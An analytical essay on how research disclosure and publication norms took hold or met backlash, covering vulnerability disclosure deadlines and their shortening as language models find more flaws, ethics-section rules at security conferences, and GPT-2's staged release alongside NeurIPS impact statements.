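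Deadlines put pressure on vendors that were still slow to fix flaws. Google founded Project Zero in 2014 to look for flaws in anyone's software, and gave vendors 90 days to fix each one before it published the details. Early in 2015 it released details of a Windows flaw two days before Microsoft's planned fix, which caused a public dispute. By 2020, vendors were meeting the 90-day deadline for 97.7 per cent of the flaws Project Zero reported, according to Security Magazine. ITPro's *Google's Project Zero trials 120 day disclosure window for new software flaws* notes that other teams, including Facebook's, modelled their policies on Google's.

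Smaller companies did not necessarily behave as well. Ruohonen, Hyrynsalmi and Leppänen, in *A Mixed Methods Probe into the Direct Disclosure of Software Vulnerabilities*, read 4,867 records from a public database of exploits (programs that attack a flaw). They found that throughout the 2000s and early 2010s, some vendors never replied, stopped replying, or insisted that the flaw was a feature. Researchers had their own norms for how long to wait, from 7 to 90 days. They usually agreed to extensions when vendors asked, but never agreed to remove an exploit. The database omits finders who published no exploit, so it may overrepresent disputes.

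| | Review of cryptography papers, 1981 | Draft disclosure standard, 2002 | 90-day deadlines, from 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settledness | A new field with a long-standing custom of open publication | Full disclosure and private reporting both common | Private reporting common, but the delay varied |
| Cost of compliance | Small, with a risk of pressure to change a paper | Finders lose some control and credit; vendors must respond | Finders wait; vendors must fix flaws quickly |
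| Proposer | A committee convened at the NSA's request | Two security researchers | A Google team that finds flaws itself |
| Reaction | One dissent; criticism from an NSF panel; partial compliance | Little enthusiasm | Early complaints from vendors, then high compliance |
| Outcome | Lasted at least a decade with little effect | Withdrawn within weeks | Widely copied until 2026 |

The norm that the security community eventually accepted was different from the one it had rejected. In 2001 Microsoft wanted people who found vulnerabilities to stay quiet while it decided what to do. The later norm gives them the right to publish on a known date, which is closer to what some of them were already doing in 1999. If Microsoft had offered money, a promise not to sue and a firm deadline in 2002, many of its critics might have accepted then.

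Some of the change needed time. Engineers had to build automatic updates, and researchers had to see what could happen to code they published. In 2002 David Litchfield demonstrated an attack on Microsoft's database software. He later realised that his code might have served as a template for the Slammer worm, and began to question whether publishing sample code was always worth the harm. But Ruohonen and colleagues found vendors ignoring reports more than twenty years after Zardoz, so time alone was not enough. Better terms for finders and pressure on vendors probably explain more of the acceptance than maturity does.

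### AI and the end of the 90-day norm

By 2025 the 90-day deadline was about as settled as a norm without legal force can be. It was based on the assumption that a flaw known to one honest finder would usually stay private for months. That assumption is now much less safe because many people can use large language models to search the same software for flaws.

OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) leaves disclosure deadlines open-ended by default because the company expected its models to find more flaws, and more complex ones, which vendors might need longer to fix.

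Events in 2026 pushed others the opposite way. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* reports that the security analyst Himanshu Anand was the eleventh person in six weeks to tell an online shop about a serious flaw when he contacted it in April. In another case, a researcher arranged for Linux distributors to have five days to prepare a fix privately. Other people had independently found the same kind of flaw and published it within hours, before any distributor had a fix ready.

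Some volunteers who maintain free software began to doubt that secrecy was worth the trouble. Coopersmith (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, quotes one who was tempted to assume that others could easily rediscover any flaw found with a language model, and to stop handling such reports in private. According to a message on the same mailing list, archived by Openwall (2026), the number of reports was causing accidental leaks, and more people could help if the reports were public. Holt (2026) replied that attackers might never look at a small project unless someone publicised its flaws. He wanted at least a few days to write and test a fix, though he did not expect 90.

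In November 2026 Project Zero replaced a policy that gave vendors 90 days to fix a flaw and customers another 30 to install the fix. Under the new policy, described in Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026), the team will publish after 90 days in almost every case, falling to 60 days from February 2027 and 30 from January 2028. The team dropped the extra month because attackers can work out a flaw from the fix almost at once. It was also finding several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year, and could no longer negotiate over each one.

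Three days later Anthropic announced that from January 2027 it would cut its own disclosure deadline from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* points out that the two organisations disagree about whether severity should affect the deadline. Project Zero ignores severity because attackers are no less likely to find a minor flaw than a serious one.

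The objections came mostly from people who would have to do the extra work. Vendors told Project Zero that an immediate change could expose customers to unfixed flaws. It might also lead vendors to prioritize Google's reports over more serious ones, and some might stop trying, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Project Zero to Cut Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days by 2028*. Project Zero delayed the 30-day deadline until 2028 but did not drop it. In ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*, security researcher Marcus Hutchins warns that maintainers will eventually "burn out and give up". People had already discovered 100,000 vulnerabilities in 2026, more than twice the total for 2025.

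These vendors had accepted deadlines for years, so their objections can't be due to the field's immaturity. They object because a shorter deadline means more work for them, as the cost explanation predicts. They also have little power to refuse, because a finder can enforce a deadline by publishing, whereas the NSA could only ask authors to cooperate.

The norm of coordinated disclosure has not collapsed. Project Zero and Anthropic still tell the vendor first and publish later, and their dispute with vendors is about how long to wait. The maintainers who want to handle reports in public doubt that a private period protects anyone. If *International Norm Disputes* is right that norms weaken when people deny their core claims, these doubts threaten coordinated disclosure more than the shorter deadlines do.

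The share of flaws that vendors fix by the deadline will be informative in 2028, but a low share could mean either that vendors reject the deadline or that they can't keep up. Extensions will help distinguish these cases, because a vendor that asks for more time still accepts that there should be a deadline. When Anthropic announced its shorter deadlines, it also gave maintainers 30 more days to fix serious flaws that had already passed the old deadline.

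## Can late rules still cause backlash? Ethics requirements at network and security conferences

Software vendors who had long accepted disclosure deadlines objected when researchers shortened them. Something similar has happened among academic security researchers. Since about 2008, security and network researchers have discussed whether authors should explain how an experiment might harm people, and few now seem to reject the idea. But when the USENIX Security conference required an explanation in every paper for 2025, it rejected many submissions without review, and it has since made the explanation optional.

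The basic norm hardly changed over those years, so this history comes closer than the others to showing one norm as a field ages. The comparison is imperfect because the field also grew much larger and enforcement became much stricter.

### Experiments without agreed limits

Computer scientists publish mostly at conferences, where a programme committee of fellow researchers chooses the papers. In 2008 Mark Allman, who studied internet traffic at the International Computer Science Institute, asked in *What Ought A Program Committee To Do?* how a committee should handle a technically good paper with a questionable experiment. His examples include a team that deliberately congested people's home internet connections with ten-second bursts of traffic. Another team tried to identify eight addresses that a laboratory had disguised before sharing its data, and got seven wrong.

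Allman concluded from the various answers he had heard that researchers had no shared view of when a measurement becomes an attack. He saw reasons for committees to reject papers whose measurements they considered attacks, but he also saw problems. Each committee would decide for itself, so authors would get uneven treatment. Rejections are private, so they would not discourage other researchers. The community might also lose useful findings. He proposed no rule and asked for a discussion first.

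Researchers had been monitoring networks since the internet's early days, when they were its main users. A limit on these experiments would therefore have been late by the definition used here, even though hardly anyone had discussed what it should be.

The discussion became more heated over botnets, networks of hijacked computers that criminals control remotely. Some researchers had taken over botnets to study them, and others questioned whether that was acceptable. In 2009 David Dittrich, Michael Bailey and Sven Dietrich wrote some of the first papers to propose ethical standards for this kind of work.

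### The Menlo Report

Dittrich and Bailey then helped write the Menlo Report, a set of ethical guidelines that the US Department of Homeland Security published in 2012. For *Ethics governance development*, Finn and Shilton (2023) interviewed 11 of the report's 15 named authors and participants. The project grew out of a government programme for sharing network data, and its writers usually met the day before or after that programme's meetings, which made it easy for computer scientists and lawyers who specialised in security to attend. The organisers invited ethicists, but none volunteered, and the people whose experiments had caused the controversies did not take part. One participant later wished the group had held focus groups to win wider support.

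The Menlo Report took its principles from the Belmont Report of 1979, which American universities apply to research on human subjects. Belmont asks researchers to respect people, weigh harms against benefits, and share both fairly. Some of the Menlo group thought these principles should cover network data, since the data came from people. Others feared this would invite burdensome regulation, and one thought obeying the law was enough. The group compromised by adding a fourth principle, respect for the law and the public interest, but didn't explain what a researcher should do when the law and the public interest conflict.

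Some computer scientists outside the group made a version of the argument for waiting. They said nobody could write such guidelines because norms differed from person to person and changed from year to year as technology improved. One of the writers recalled this as perhaps "the prevailing view at one point in some of the rooms" where they presented the draft.

The draft drew 16 public comments, and the department never turned it into a regulation. Its influence came mostly through conferences. In 2009, when two of the Menlo writers sat on its programme committee, the Internet Measurement Conference had told authors to consider ethical standards. USENIX Security added a request in 2013, but only for papers about human subjects or their private data. The other three leading security conferences, NDSS, CCS and IEEE S&P, followed between 2015 and 2017.

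These requests placed no burden on most authors, and many may not have noticed them. According to *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, a study by Florian Hantke and three colleagues, none of the four leading security conferences mentioned the Menlo Report in a call for papers until 2022. They suggest that the debate had stayed within a small group already interested in ethics. The Menlo Report's writers disagree about what they achieved. One told Finn and Shilton that the conferences' requirements were "a clear victory", while another denied that the security community had ever come together on the subject.

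### Encore and the SIGCOMM statement

In *Encore*, Burnett and Feamster (2015) wanted to measure which websites governments block. Website owners added code to their pages that made each visitor's browser try to reach a site that might be blocked. The researchers then combined the results with visitors' approximate locations to get an up-to-date picture of filtering around the world (Narayanan and Zevenbergen, 2015, *Ethical Considerations for Web based Censorship Measurement*).

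The visitors did not know they were taking part. The University of Sydney's *Ethics in Networked Systems Research* gives the example of someone in Beijing whose laptop keeps requesting the website of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China. After discussing the risks with others, Burnett and Feamster limited their measurements to Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. *Bit by Bit*, a book by the sociologist Matthew Salganik, explains that this made the experiment less conspicuous because ordinary web pages often make browsers contact those sites. The ethics boards at Burnett and Feamster's universities did not treat the project as research on human subjects.

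The programme committee of SIGCOMM, a leading networking conference, liked the technical work but worried that nobody had asked the visitors for consent. It published the paper with a statement of its concerns on the first page, which SIGCOMM had never done before. The committee said much of the controversy arose because the community "does not yet have widely accepted guidelines" for experiments that measure censorship.

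The Menlo Report had been available for three years by then. Its principles were general, so the committee could reasonably say that no specific rule covered Encore. But the dispute also suggests that a published guideline has little effect until the people who choose papers accept it. As with the bird flu papers of 2011, reviewers had to work out a rule after the experiment was finished, when rejection would have denied the researchers a publication without undoing any risk to the visitors.

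SIGCOMM held a workshop on ethics that year for 55 people from computing, law, philosophy and social science. Participants recommended that committees and researchers discuss a study's ethics as the work develops, rather than leaving it to a single verdict at the end. They also suggested publishing fictionalised versions of rejected studies, so that others could learn from them without embarrassing anyone. That would have helped with Allman's worry that other researchers learned nothing from private rejections.

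### A short section in every paper

Allman returned to the problem with Craig Partridge, another network researcher, in *Addressing Ethical Considerations in Network Measurement Papers*. They argue that authors and the committees judging their papers often worked from different ethical ideas. They wanted every network measurement paper to include a section on whether collecting the data could harm anyone and whether someone could use current techniques to extract private information from it. Authors who answered yes to either question would explain what they had done about the risk.

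Partridge and Allman kept the list short because they preferred two questions that caught 80 per cent of the problems to a list that filled several pages and still missed some. Authors with nothing to report could say so in a sentence. Partridge and Allman did not specify which experiments were wrong, and they could not entirely agree on that themselves, since they differed over when a burst of test traffic becomes seriously harmful. They expected published sections to give researchers examples from which shared norms could develop.

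Their proposal answers a common argument for waiting, that a community should agree on what rules should contain before anyone writes them. Researchers who disagree about an experiment can still agree to describe their reasoning, which makes the disagreement easier to see. A longer version of the proposal in 2016 had four questions. Even so, none of the four leading security conferences required an ethics section in every paper until 2025.

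### The "hypocrite commits"

In 2021 a study of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used free operating system, made many more people aware of the subject. Researchers at the University of Minnesota wanted to know whether someone could slip security flaws into free software by disguising them as improvements. They sent the kernel's developers flawed changes, which they called "hypocrite commits", without asking permission.

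*Ethics in Computer Security Research* reports that the researchers had not realised they were experimenting on people. Reviewers at IEEE S&P advised them to consult their university's ethics board. The board, trained to look for patients and volunteers, overlooked the developers who spent time examining the changes and decided that the study did not involve human subjects. The conference accepted the paper, but the researchers withdrew it after the developers objected.

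The affair was a fairly mild trigger event. In 2022 IEEE S&P and USENIX Security set up research ethics committees. When a reviewer flags a paper, a committee member questions the authors and makes a recommendation, and the programme chairs decide. Nine of the 20 researchers whom Hantke and colleagues interviewed linked the growing attention to ethics to the Linux study. One thought the study had only sped up changes that were already coming as society became more sensitive to ethical issues.

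The growth of the conferences also mattered. Programme committees once met in a single room and discussed every paper, so someone could raise an ethical worry in conversation. Submissions to the leading security conferences have more than doubled since 2020, and reviewers now need forms and procedures to raise such worries.

### Was the rejection rate really over 20 per cent?

USENIX Security's rule for 2025 was much broader than its request of 2013. Every paper needed a section on ethics, even if the authors thought there was nothing to discuss. Authors also had to attest that they had read the ethics guidelines and believed their research was ethical. The conference gave them one extra page to cover both the ethics section and a new section on making data and code available.

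The first announcement did not make the new requirement very clear. In June 2024, USENIX (2024) listed an "extra page to discuss" ethics among the main changes. An author who read only that list could easily have thought the page was optional. A later version calls the discussion "mandatory", and USENIX's updated submission rules for the second of the year's two cycles specify the section's title and position.

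The conference's figures support the first-cycle rate of over 20 per cent that Hantke and colleagues report, but they don't isolate the effect of the ethics rule. *An Analysis of the Peer Review Process in Security* (Doupé, 2025) quotes the programme chairs, who reported rejecting 350 of 2,385 submissions for breaking the submission policies, 245 in the first cycle and 105 in the second. If the submissions were split evenly between the cycles, the rates were 20.5 per cent and 8.8 per cent.

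The chairs' total of 245 papers includes those that broke any of the policies, which also covered length, formatting and anonymity. Hantke and colleagues call missing ethics sections the primary reason for the rejections. If that means more than half, at least 123 papers were rejected for lacking one. If submissions were split evenly between cycles, USENIX Security rejected about 10 to 20 per cent of first-cycle submissions unread because they had no ethics section.

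The lower rate in the second cycle suggests that most of these authors had made a mistake and were not protesting. Clearer instructions would not usually change the mind of someone who refuses on principle to write about ethics. But she might give in because she needs the publication, so the lower rate does not show that authors had come to like the rule.

### From compulsory to optional

The requirement changed again the following year. According to *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025), papers for the 2026 meeting had to include a separate page analysing how the research might affect each group with a stake in it.

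In July 2026 the conference dropped the requirement. USENIX's *Announcement and Preliminary Call for Papers* (2026) says that for 2027 an ethics appendix is "no longer mandatory (but is strongly encouraged)". Reviewers will still assess the ethics of every paper, and the conference can still reject one on ethical grounds. The organisers expect established methods to need little discussion, and want authors and reviewers to focus on new or substantial risks. Authors must still include an appendix on sharing data and code.

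Repeal counts as backlash here only if resistance caused it. USENIX gave no reason for the change. Its organisers may have responded to complaints, decided that routine statements wasted reviewers' time, or preferred a different policy from the previous year's. They kept the other compulsory appendix, so a general dislike of paperwork is a less likely explanation.

### What researchers disliked

Hantke and colleagues offer the best evidence of how researchers felt about the rule. They examined 99 calls for papers from the four leading security conferences, dating back to 1998, and 37 review forms from 2019 onwards. They also interviewed ten senior researchers, mostly former conference chairs, and ten junior ones between April 2025 and January 2026.

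Interviewees broadly agreed that conferences should be able to reject unethical research, even when its results are impressive. They disagreed about making every author write an ethics section. More than half said such sections helped them reflect on their work, and one had thought more about ethics for USENIX Security 2025 than for any other conference. But a former programme chair said that "almost anyone I've talked to hates it", mainly because the conference enforced the rule by rejecting papers without review.

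Several interviewees warned that too much regulation could provoke a backlash and encourage token compliance. One compared the rule to strict password policies, which can lead people to reuse passwords or choose weaker ones. There were already signs of token compliance. Two junior researchers said they had copied wording from other papers or had an AI model write the ethics section.

Some of these people may have had little to say about ethics. Six interviewees thought that certain work, such as cryptography or analysing code on one's own computer, did not need a detailed ethics discussion, and some researchers in these areas did not know what to write. Several interviewees suggested a checklist like the one NeurIPS uses. Ethics sections were already standard in research on how people use security tools, so the rule required almost nothing new there.

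The best argument for requiring an ethics section from everyone is that researchers with the most serious ethical problems often don't realise they have any. The Linux researchers, for example, didn't think of the kernel's developers as subjects of an experiment, so a voluntary section would probably not have helped them. A compulsory one might have, if it had required them to say whose time or safety the study would affect.

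Half of the interviewees complained that conferences kept changing their guidelines. Authors often send a rejected paper to another conference, and may have to rewrite its ethics section each time or risk another rejection over a detail. One senior researcher said that each new set of chairs wants to experiment, and that they run "a little too many experiments without evaluating them". Another interviewee knew of a paper that one leading conference had rejected on ethical grounds and another had accepted. Allman had predicted this kind of inconsistency in 2008.

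The interviews probably understate the anger. People who agree to discuss research ethics for over an hour are likely to care about it more than their colleagues do. Hantke and colleagues also recruited the junior researchers from people who had published papers at the conferences in 2025, so they could not have included someone who lost her only submission over a missing section and never published it at one of these conferences.

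### How settled was the practice?

USENIX Security's rule was late, because leaving ethics out of papers was still routine in most of the field. Hantke and colleagues searched papers for ethics-related terms and found almost none until the late 2000s. By 2024 such terms appeared in 22.3 per cent of papers at the four conferences, and in 28.3 per cent at USENIX Security. A paper counted if it contained a single such phrase, so the share that properly discussed ethics was presumably smaller.

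Researchers who did discuss ethics had no common standard. *Ethics in Computer Security Research* examined all 1,154 papers that the same conferences published in 2024. Authors tended to mention ethics board approval, protection of human subjects, and coordinated disclosure of software flaws, but they seldom weighed the harms of their research against its benefits. The 24 researchers interviewed for the study had a strong desire to act ethically, but there was little consistency in how they made decisions. By then the Department of Homeland Security had archived the Menlo Report without replacing it.

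| | Menlo Report, 2012 | Partridge and Allman's proposal | USENIX Security rule, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settledness | Risky measurements routine; no shared view of their ethics | Few papers discussed ethics | Most papers still did not mention ethics |
| Cost of compliance | None unless a conference or ethics board adopted it | A sentence to a page | About the same, but leaving it out could cost the paper |
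| Proposer | Computer scientists, lawyers and officials | Two network researchers | The conference's organisers |
| Reaction | 16 public comments; some doubt that norms could be written down | No leading security conference required it of every paper for years | Many accidental breaches, some anger and some token compliance |
| Outcome | Never became a regulation; conferences borrowed from it | Similar to the later USENIX rule | Optional from 2027 |

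The two proposals on the right of the table ask for similar things, yet people had much more reason to object to the later one. An author who thinks her work is harmless can write a sentence saying so in a few minutes, but if she forgets, she may have to wait months for another chance to submit. Much of the anger in 2025 seems to have been about this penalty. An explanation of backlash based on how much a rule burdens authors therefore needs to include penalties as well as the work of complying.

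### The norm, its enforcement or its yearly changes

The disputes in these studies were mostly about which papers needed an ethics discussion, what it should contain, and what should happen to authors who left it out. Hardly anyone argued that security researchers should be free to ignore the people they might harm. *International Norm Disputes* would predict that a norm survives disputes about its application, and this one has. USENIX's latest policy keeps ethical review and removes only the compulsory ethics section.

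Enforcement probably caused more resentment than the yearly changes. The chair who said that almost everyone hated the section blamed the rejection of papers without review, whereas people who complained about changing guidelines often asked for stable, shared ones. But the first rejections also followed a change in the rules, so the two causes are hard to separate. A strict rule that had stayed the same for five years would probably surprise few people.

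USENIX could publish the reasons for the 245 first-cycle rejections and say how many of the authors had submitted to the conference before. If regular authors missed the section about as often as newcomers, many of them may have been relying on the previous year's rules. The conference already plans a three-day grace period for uploading data and code in 2027. It could also give a random half of the authors who leave out a required section three days to add it, then survey both groups. If the authors who got more time resented the rule much less, that would suggest enforcement was the main problem.

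Testing the effect of yearly rule changes would take longer. The organizers of two conferences with similar rules and penalties could agree that one will leave its wording unchanged for three years while the other revises its wording every year. Researchers could then count how many authors break each rule to see whether people can keep up, and measure how much text is copied to see how seriously they take the rules.

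The 2027 papers will be a simpler test of support for the norm. Authors who submitted in August 2026 no longer had to write about ethics, and the conference can count how many did so anyway. If nearly all of them included an appendix, authors may have kept the habit without the penalty. A return to around the 2024 level would suggest that most people had complied only because they had to. Reviewers still assess ethics, so some authors will include an appendix to be safe. Someone would also need to read the appendices to see whether they discuss the experiment or repeat the same few sentences.

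## Was being early the problem? Machine learning's first publication norms

Five years before USENIX Security made every author write about ethics, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS tried something very similar. The idea came from *It's Time to Do Something*, a 2018 proposal by the computer scientist Brent Hecht and colleagues. They complained that computing papers described the benefits of new work but left out the risks, calling this "a serious and embarrassing intellectual lapse". They wanted reviewers to start asking authors about possible harms.

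They had large harms in mind, such as lost privacy, threats to democracy and unemployment. They chose peer review mostly because every paper already had to go through it, so nobody would need to set up a new institution. In his doctoral thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane calls this an opportunistic kind of governance. The thesis draws on 42 interviews with people in AI research and follows the two main publication norms, NeurIPS's impact statements and OpenAI's staged release of the language model GPT-2, that the field tried in these years.

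### GPT-2 in four sizes

In 2018, the research company OpenAI began to doubt whether it should keep publishing everything. Some of its staff helped write a report that year on malicious uses of AI, which discussed whether researchers should delay or withhold some results for security reasons. Soon afterwards, the company said in its new charter that it expected to publish less in future because of safety and security concerns.

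On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model it had trained to predict the next word in a large collection of text from the internet. The model could continue two sentences about scientists finding unicorns in the Andes into a fairly convincing news story, which included a Dr Jorge Pérez of the University of La Paz. AI researchers normally posted a model like this online for anyone to download, but OpenAI at first posted only the smallest of four versions. It had 117 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), while the largest had 1.5 billion. OpenAI released the two middle sizes by late August and the largest on 5 November.

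In a staged release, a lab puts out a small model, watches for misuse, and uses what it learns to decide when to release a larger one. OpenAI worried that people would use GPT-2 to mass-produce misleading news articles and abusive posts, but it called the policy an experiment and said it was "not sure that it is the right decision today".

OpenAI's staff were also thinking about later models. One senior employee told Shevlane that if the field didn't start changing its publication norms while the idea still seemed "like a big joke", it would not be ready five years later, when the norms would matter a great deal. This is almost exactly the general argument for introducing norms early. There was also some urgency, because in January 2019 a team at Google had listed "generating realistic, long articles" among the exciting uses of a similar technique. OpenAI wanted to raise the question of misuse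 before another lab released such a model in the usual way.

The policy was early relative to the danger, since nobody had yet seen people misuse a model like GPT-2 on a large scale. But posting models online was already routine in AI research, so the proposal was late by the definition used here.

### A warning that sounded like a boast

Many researchers accused OpenAI of seeking publicity. It had briefed a few journalists before the announcement, and one researcher complained on Twitter that reporters had learned of the work before other researchers did. The company was also moving away from its non-profit status and raising money. Some researchers feared that the public would expect too much of AI, and that funding would disappear when the technology disappointed them.

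Shevlane thinks staged release invites this suspicion. To justify holding back a model, a lab has to say what is new and powerful about it, which is also a claim to scientific credit. University researchers already felt that company labs got more than their share of credit. AI also tends to advance in small steps, so it is hard to say which step is dangerous. GPT-2 had improved on the previous best score by 0.8 points on one standard test of predicting words in Wikipedia articles, and a researcher tweeted "So it's dangerous now" with an upside-down smiling face.

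Other critics objected to losing access to the model. They saw it as their job to find out what a model could and couldn't do, and thought they could help find defences against misuse. In May, OpenAI offered to share the larger versions with outside researchers, but in August it named only four partner groups. Everyone else had to wait for the public release.

### Copies and imitators

Several groups soon trained models of their own. In late May 2019 a team at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI published Grover, a model designed to write fake news so that they could study how to detect it. Volunteers rated its propaganda as more trustworthy than propaganda written by people. The team did not post the largest version online but sent it to researchers who asked by email. Grover's lead author, Rowan Zellers, told Shevlane that withholding such models was the biggest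 danger, because researchers who couldn't study them would have no defense when an adversary built one.

In June, Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, announced that he had reproduced the largest GPT-2 and would release it unless someone changed his mind. He had spent about 200 hours on the project and used around $43,000 worth of computing time that Google had given him. His copy turned out to be much weaker than the original. Jack Clark, who led OpenAI's policy team, called him the next day and explained the risks in more detail than the company had published. Leahy found him reasonable but still leaned towards releasing the model.

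Leahy then spoke to a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to make very advanced AI safe. The researcher thought GPT-2 would probably do little harm, but he saw OpenAI's policy as a first attempt to make AI labs more cautious before they built something far more powerful. Leahy immediately changed his mind and kept his model offline, as he did not want to become the "famous case" of the first person to break the norm.

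Two graduate students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released a full-sized copy of GPT-2 in August. They had wanted to study the original but could not get access to it. In September a team at the software company Salesforce released a slightly larger model that let users choose the style of the text, including that of a conspiracy-theory forum. The team argued that scientists could not be expected to restrain themselves and that openness would help others combat misuse.

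Google's cloud computing service gave Leahy and the Brown students free computing time, and the Grover and Salesforce teams also thanked it for help. Gokaslan thought Google wanted people to train large models on its chips so that later users would have to rent those chips. A supplier of computing power could have supported staged release by restricting access to its machines, but Google had a commercial reason to help people copy the model.

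Most of the groups that could have undermined the policy chose not to. Hugging Face, a company committed to open AI research, said it would not release a bigger model until OpenAI did. The Israeli company AI21 thought the fake-news risk was overstated but followed OpenAI's schedule out of respect for colleagues who had thought hard about the problem. A team from Facebook and Harvard withheld a model of similar size, and the chip maker NVIDIA published the code for a larger one but not the model.

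Counting the Grover team and Leahy, six of these eight groups held back their largest models at least until others had released theirs. The backlash was only moderate if measured by the share of groups that refused to comply, but once one group released a model, anyone could download a copy. If eight groups each had a 90 per cent chance of holding back, and decided independently, the chance that all eight would do so is 0.9⁸, or about 43 per cent. Szilard had the same problem with the Paris team in 1939.

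Shevlane considers the staged release a partial success. He estimates that about four to seven months passed before a malicious user could download something comparable to the largest GPT-2. When OpenAI released that version in November, it reported that it had not yet seen the large volume of machine-written disinformation it had feared. A staff member admitted that the copies had also influenced the decision.

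### Why open publication left the norm little to hold on to

According to Shevlane, staged release was fragile because of how AI research is organised. The roughly 1,000 papers at one leading conference in 2020 came from nearly 500 organisations, and more than half of the papers had only university authors. Universities can seldom stop their researchers from publishing. Each paper adds a little to methods that everyone already has, so a rival can usually reproduce a new model from the published literature, and will probably earn a publication by doing so.

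Companies have more control over their staff. They review papers before publication, and they employ lawyers and press officers who worry about scandals. A doctoral student told Shevlane that a company can say to its researchers, "I'm paying you $200,000 a year, this is the least you can do". In early 2020, Google and Microsoft trained large language models but did not release them, at least partly because of the risks.

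OpenAI relied on this kind of control for its next model. GPT-3, which it described in May 2020, took more than 100 times as much computing power to train as GPT-2, so few others could copy it quickly. OpenAI kept the model on its own servers and let people use it over the internet. It could watch what they did, refuse risky applications and cut off anyone who broke its rules. Outside researchers could also study GPT-3's behaviour without receiving a copy, which removed one of the main grievances about GPT-2. This arrangement made money for OpenAI and let it restrict the model without its rivals' agreement.

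Shevlane's argument explains why a norm can fail even when most people comply, but openness can't be the whole reason. Security researchers also publish openly, and many came to accept a 90-day delay. The vendor fixes the flaw during that time, so the purpose of the delay is clear. Nobody could issue a fix for GPT-2. Delaying its release gave people time to prepare for machine-written propaganda, but it was unclear who should prepare or how anyone would know when they had finished.

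### A paragraph on harm in every paper

NeurIPS took up Hecht's proposal in 2020, after complaints about several papers at the previous year's conference, including one that described a system for generating a picture of a person's face from a recording of their voice. A member of the organising team told Shevlane that a colleague had shown the programme chairs Hecht's proposal and that it "made a lot of sense to us".

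Every paper had to include a section on its broader impact, covering its ethical aspects and possible effects on society, good and bad. Researchers whose work was very theoretical could write that this did not apply to them. Reviewers could not reject a paper solely because this section was poor, but they could flag a paper for ethical concerns. If a flagged paper had strong technical reviews, the organisers sent it to a group of ethics advisers.

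*Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) reports that 13 papers reached the advisers. NeurIPS rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised their statements or removed problematic data. The other two presumably needed no changes. The conference received over 9,000 submissions that year, so an author's chance of having a paper rejected on ethical grounds was tiny.

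Prunkl and colleagues expected some benefits, such as earlier warning of risks, but they also listed many ways the rule could go wrong. Authors might write uninformative statements, resent the work, or conclude that a paragraph had dealt with the ethics of their research. The statements also came after the research was over, too late to change the experiment. Reviewers would have to judge without agreed norms, as they had with the SIGCOMM censorship paper of 2015.

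An earlier experiment with British research grants suggested that authors would need help. A funder asked nanoscientists to list any environmental, health or social risks of their proposed projects. Most wrote about laboratory safety. Very few mentioned the environment, and none mentioned future effects on society. Some later said they had felt they lacked the knowledge to answer.

### What authors wrote and what they thought

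*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) covers all 1,898 statements from papers accepted to the 2020 conference. About 10 per cent of papers opted out, usually with something like "not applicable". The average statement was 169 words. Even in theory papers, where authors had explicit permission to skip the exercise, three quarters wrote something. Authors used more words related to "positive" than to "negative", and about twice as many related to "strength" as to "limitation".

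Outright refusal was therefore uncommon, but it is harder to tell how much of the compliance was superficial. In *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time*, Abuhamad and Rheault (2020) surveyed 50 researchers, 37 of whom had submitted papers to the conference. A large majority of those 37 spent less than two hours on the statement, and more than three quarters believed that reviewers ignored it. Among all respondents, 56 per cent thought that "broader impact" was the wrong way to frame the requirement.

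Some respondents were scathing. "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels", one wrote. Another called the statement one more burden on overworked researchers. Several said they weren't qualified to predict how people would use their work, or that it was too far from any application for a prediction to be worth much. Others valued the exercise because it made them think. Abuhamad and Rheault recruited people through social media, mailing lists and chat groups, so people with strong opinions may have been more likely to answer. But the most common request was only for examples of good statements, which 92 per cent said would have helped.

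The organisers deliberately kept their instructions vague. They hoped that authors would work out over time what belonged in a statement, using the first year's papers as precedents. This is a reasonable way to develop a norm in an unsettled field, but that year's authors had to meet a requirement that nobody had properly explained. Almost 90 per cent of survey respondents who had submitted papers thought it was unclear how reviewers would assess their statements.

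One academic told Shevlane that authors also had a bad incentive. They mainly wanted their papers accepted, so they avoided saying anything that might annoy a reviewer and wrote about safe subjects such as climate change. Something similar happened at ICLR, where one paper said its work was relevant to building human-level AI, which might escape human control. A reviewer asked for a discussion of the paper's own specific implications. The revised version replaced the warning with a statement that the authors could foresee no negative effects on society.

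### From statement to checklist

NeurIPS dropped the compulsory section in 2021. The new chairs had considered a survey of authors, a workshop on the statements, and similar efforts in other fields, and concluded that authors wanted more guidance about responsible research and more freedom in how they discussed it. They replaced the section with a checklist on which authors reported, among other things, whether their paper discussed any potential negative effects on society. Authors could put that discussion wherever they liked.

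The chairs expanded ethics review at the same time. They recruited 105 ethics reviewers, who now looked at flagged papers whether or not the conference was likely to accept them. The chairs described the process as educational. That year NeurIPS accepted eight papers on condition that the authors make changes, and rejected one on ethical grounds. The reviewing was still inconsistent, since two committees flagged almost entirely different papers.

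Shevlane doubts that ethics review did much about dangerous research. A 2021 paper presented a method for identifying chess players from their style of play, which might also help identify anonymous writers. The conference organisers asked for more discussion of this risk. The authors added a section arguing that researchers should study such methods in harmless settings like chess first, and the conference accepted the paper. The method was as easy to misuse as before, although readers were more likely to know about the problem.

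A conference could hardly adopt much stricter publication norms. In May 2021, the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose partners include technology companies, universities and civil-society groups, published six recommendations on responsible publication. It listed the potential to shift the field's paradigm among the features that can make research riskier. But conferences most want to publish papers with that potential, and their members would revolt if they rejected many such papers.

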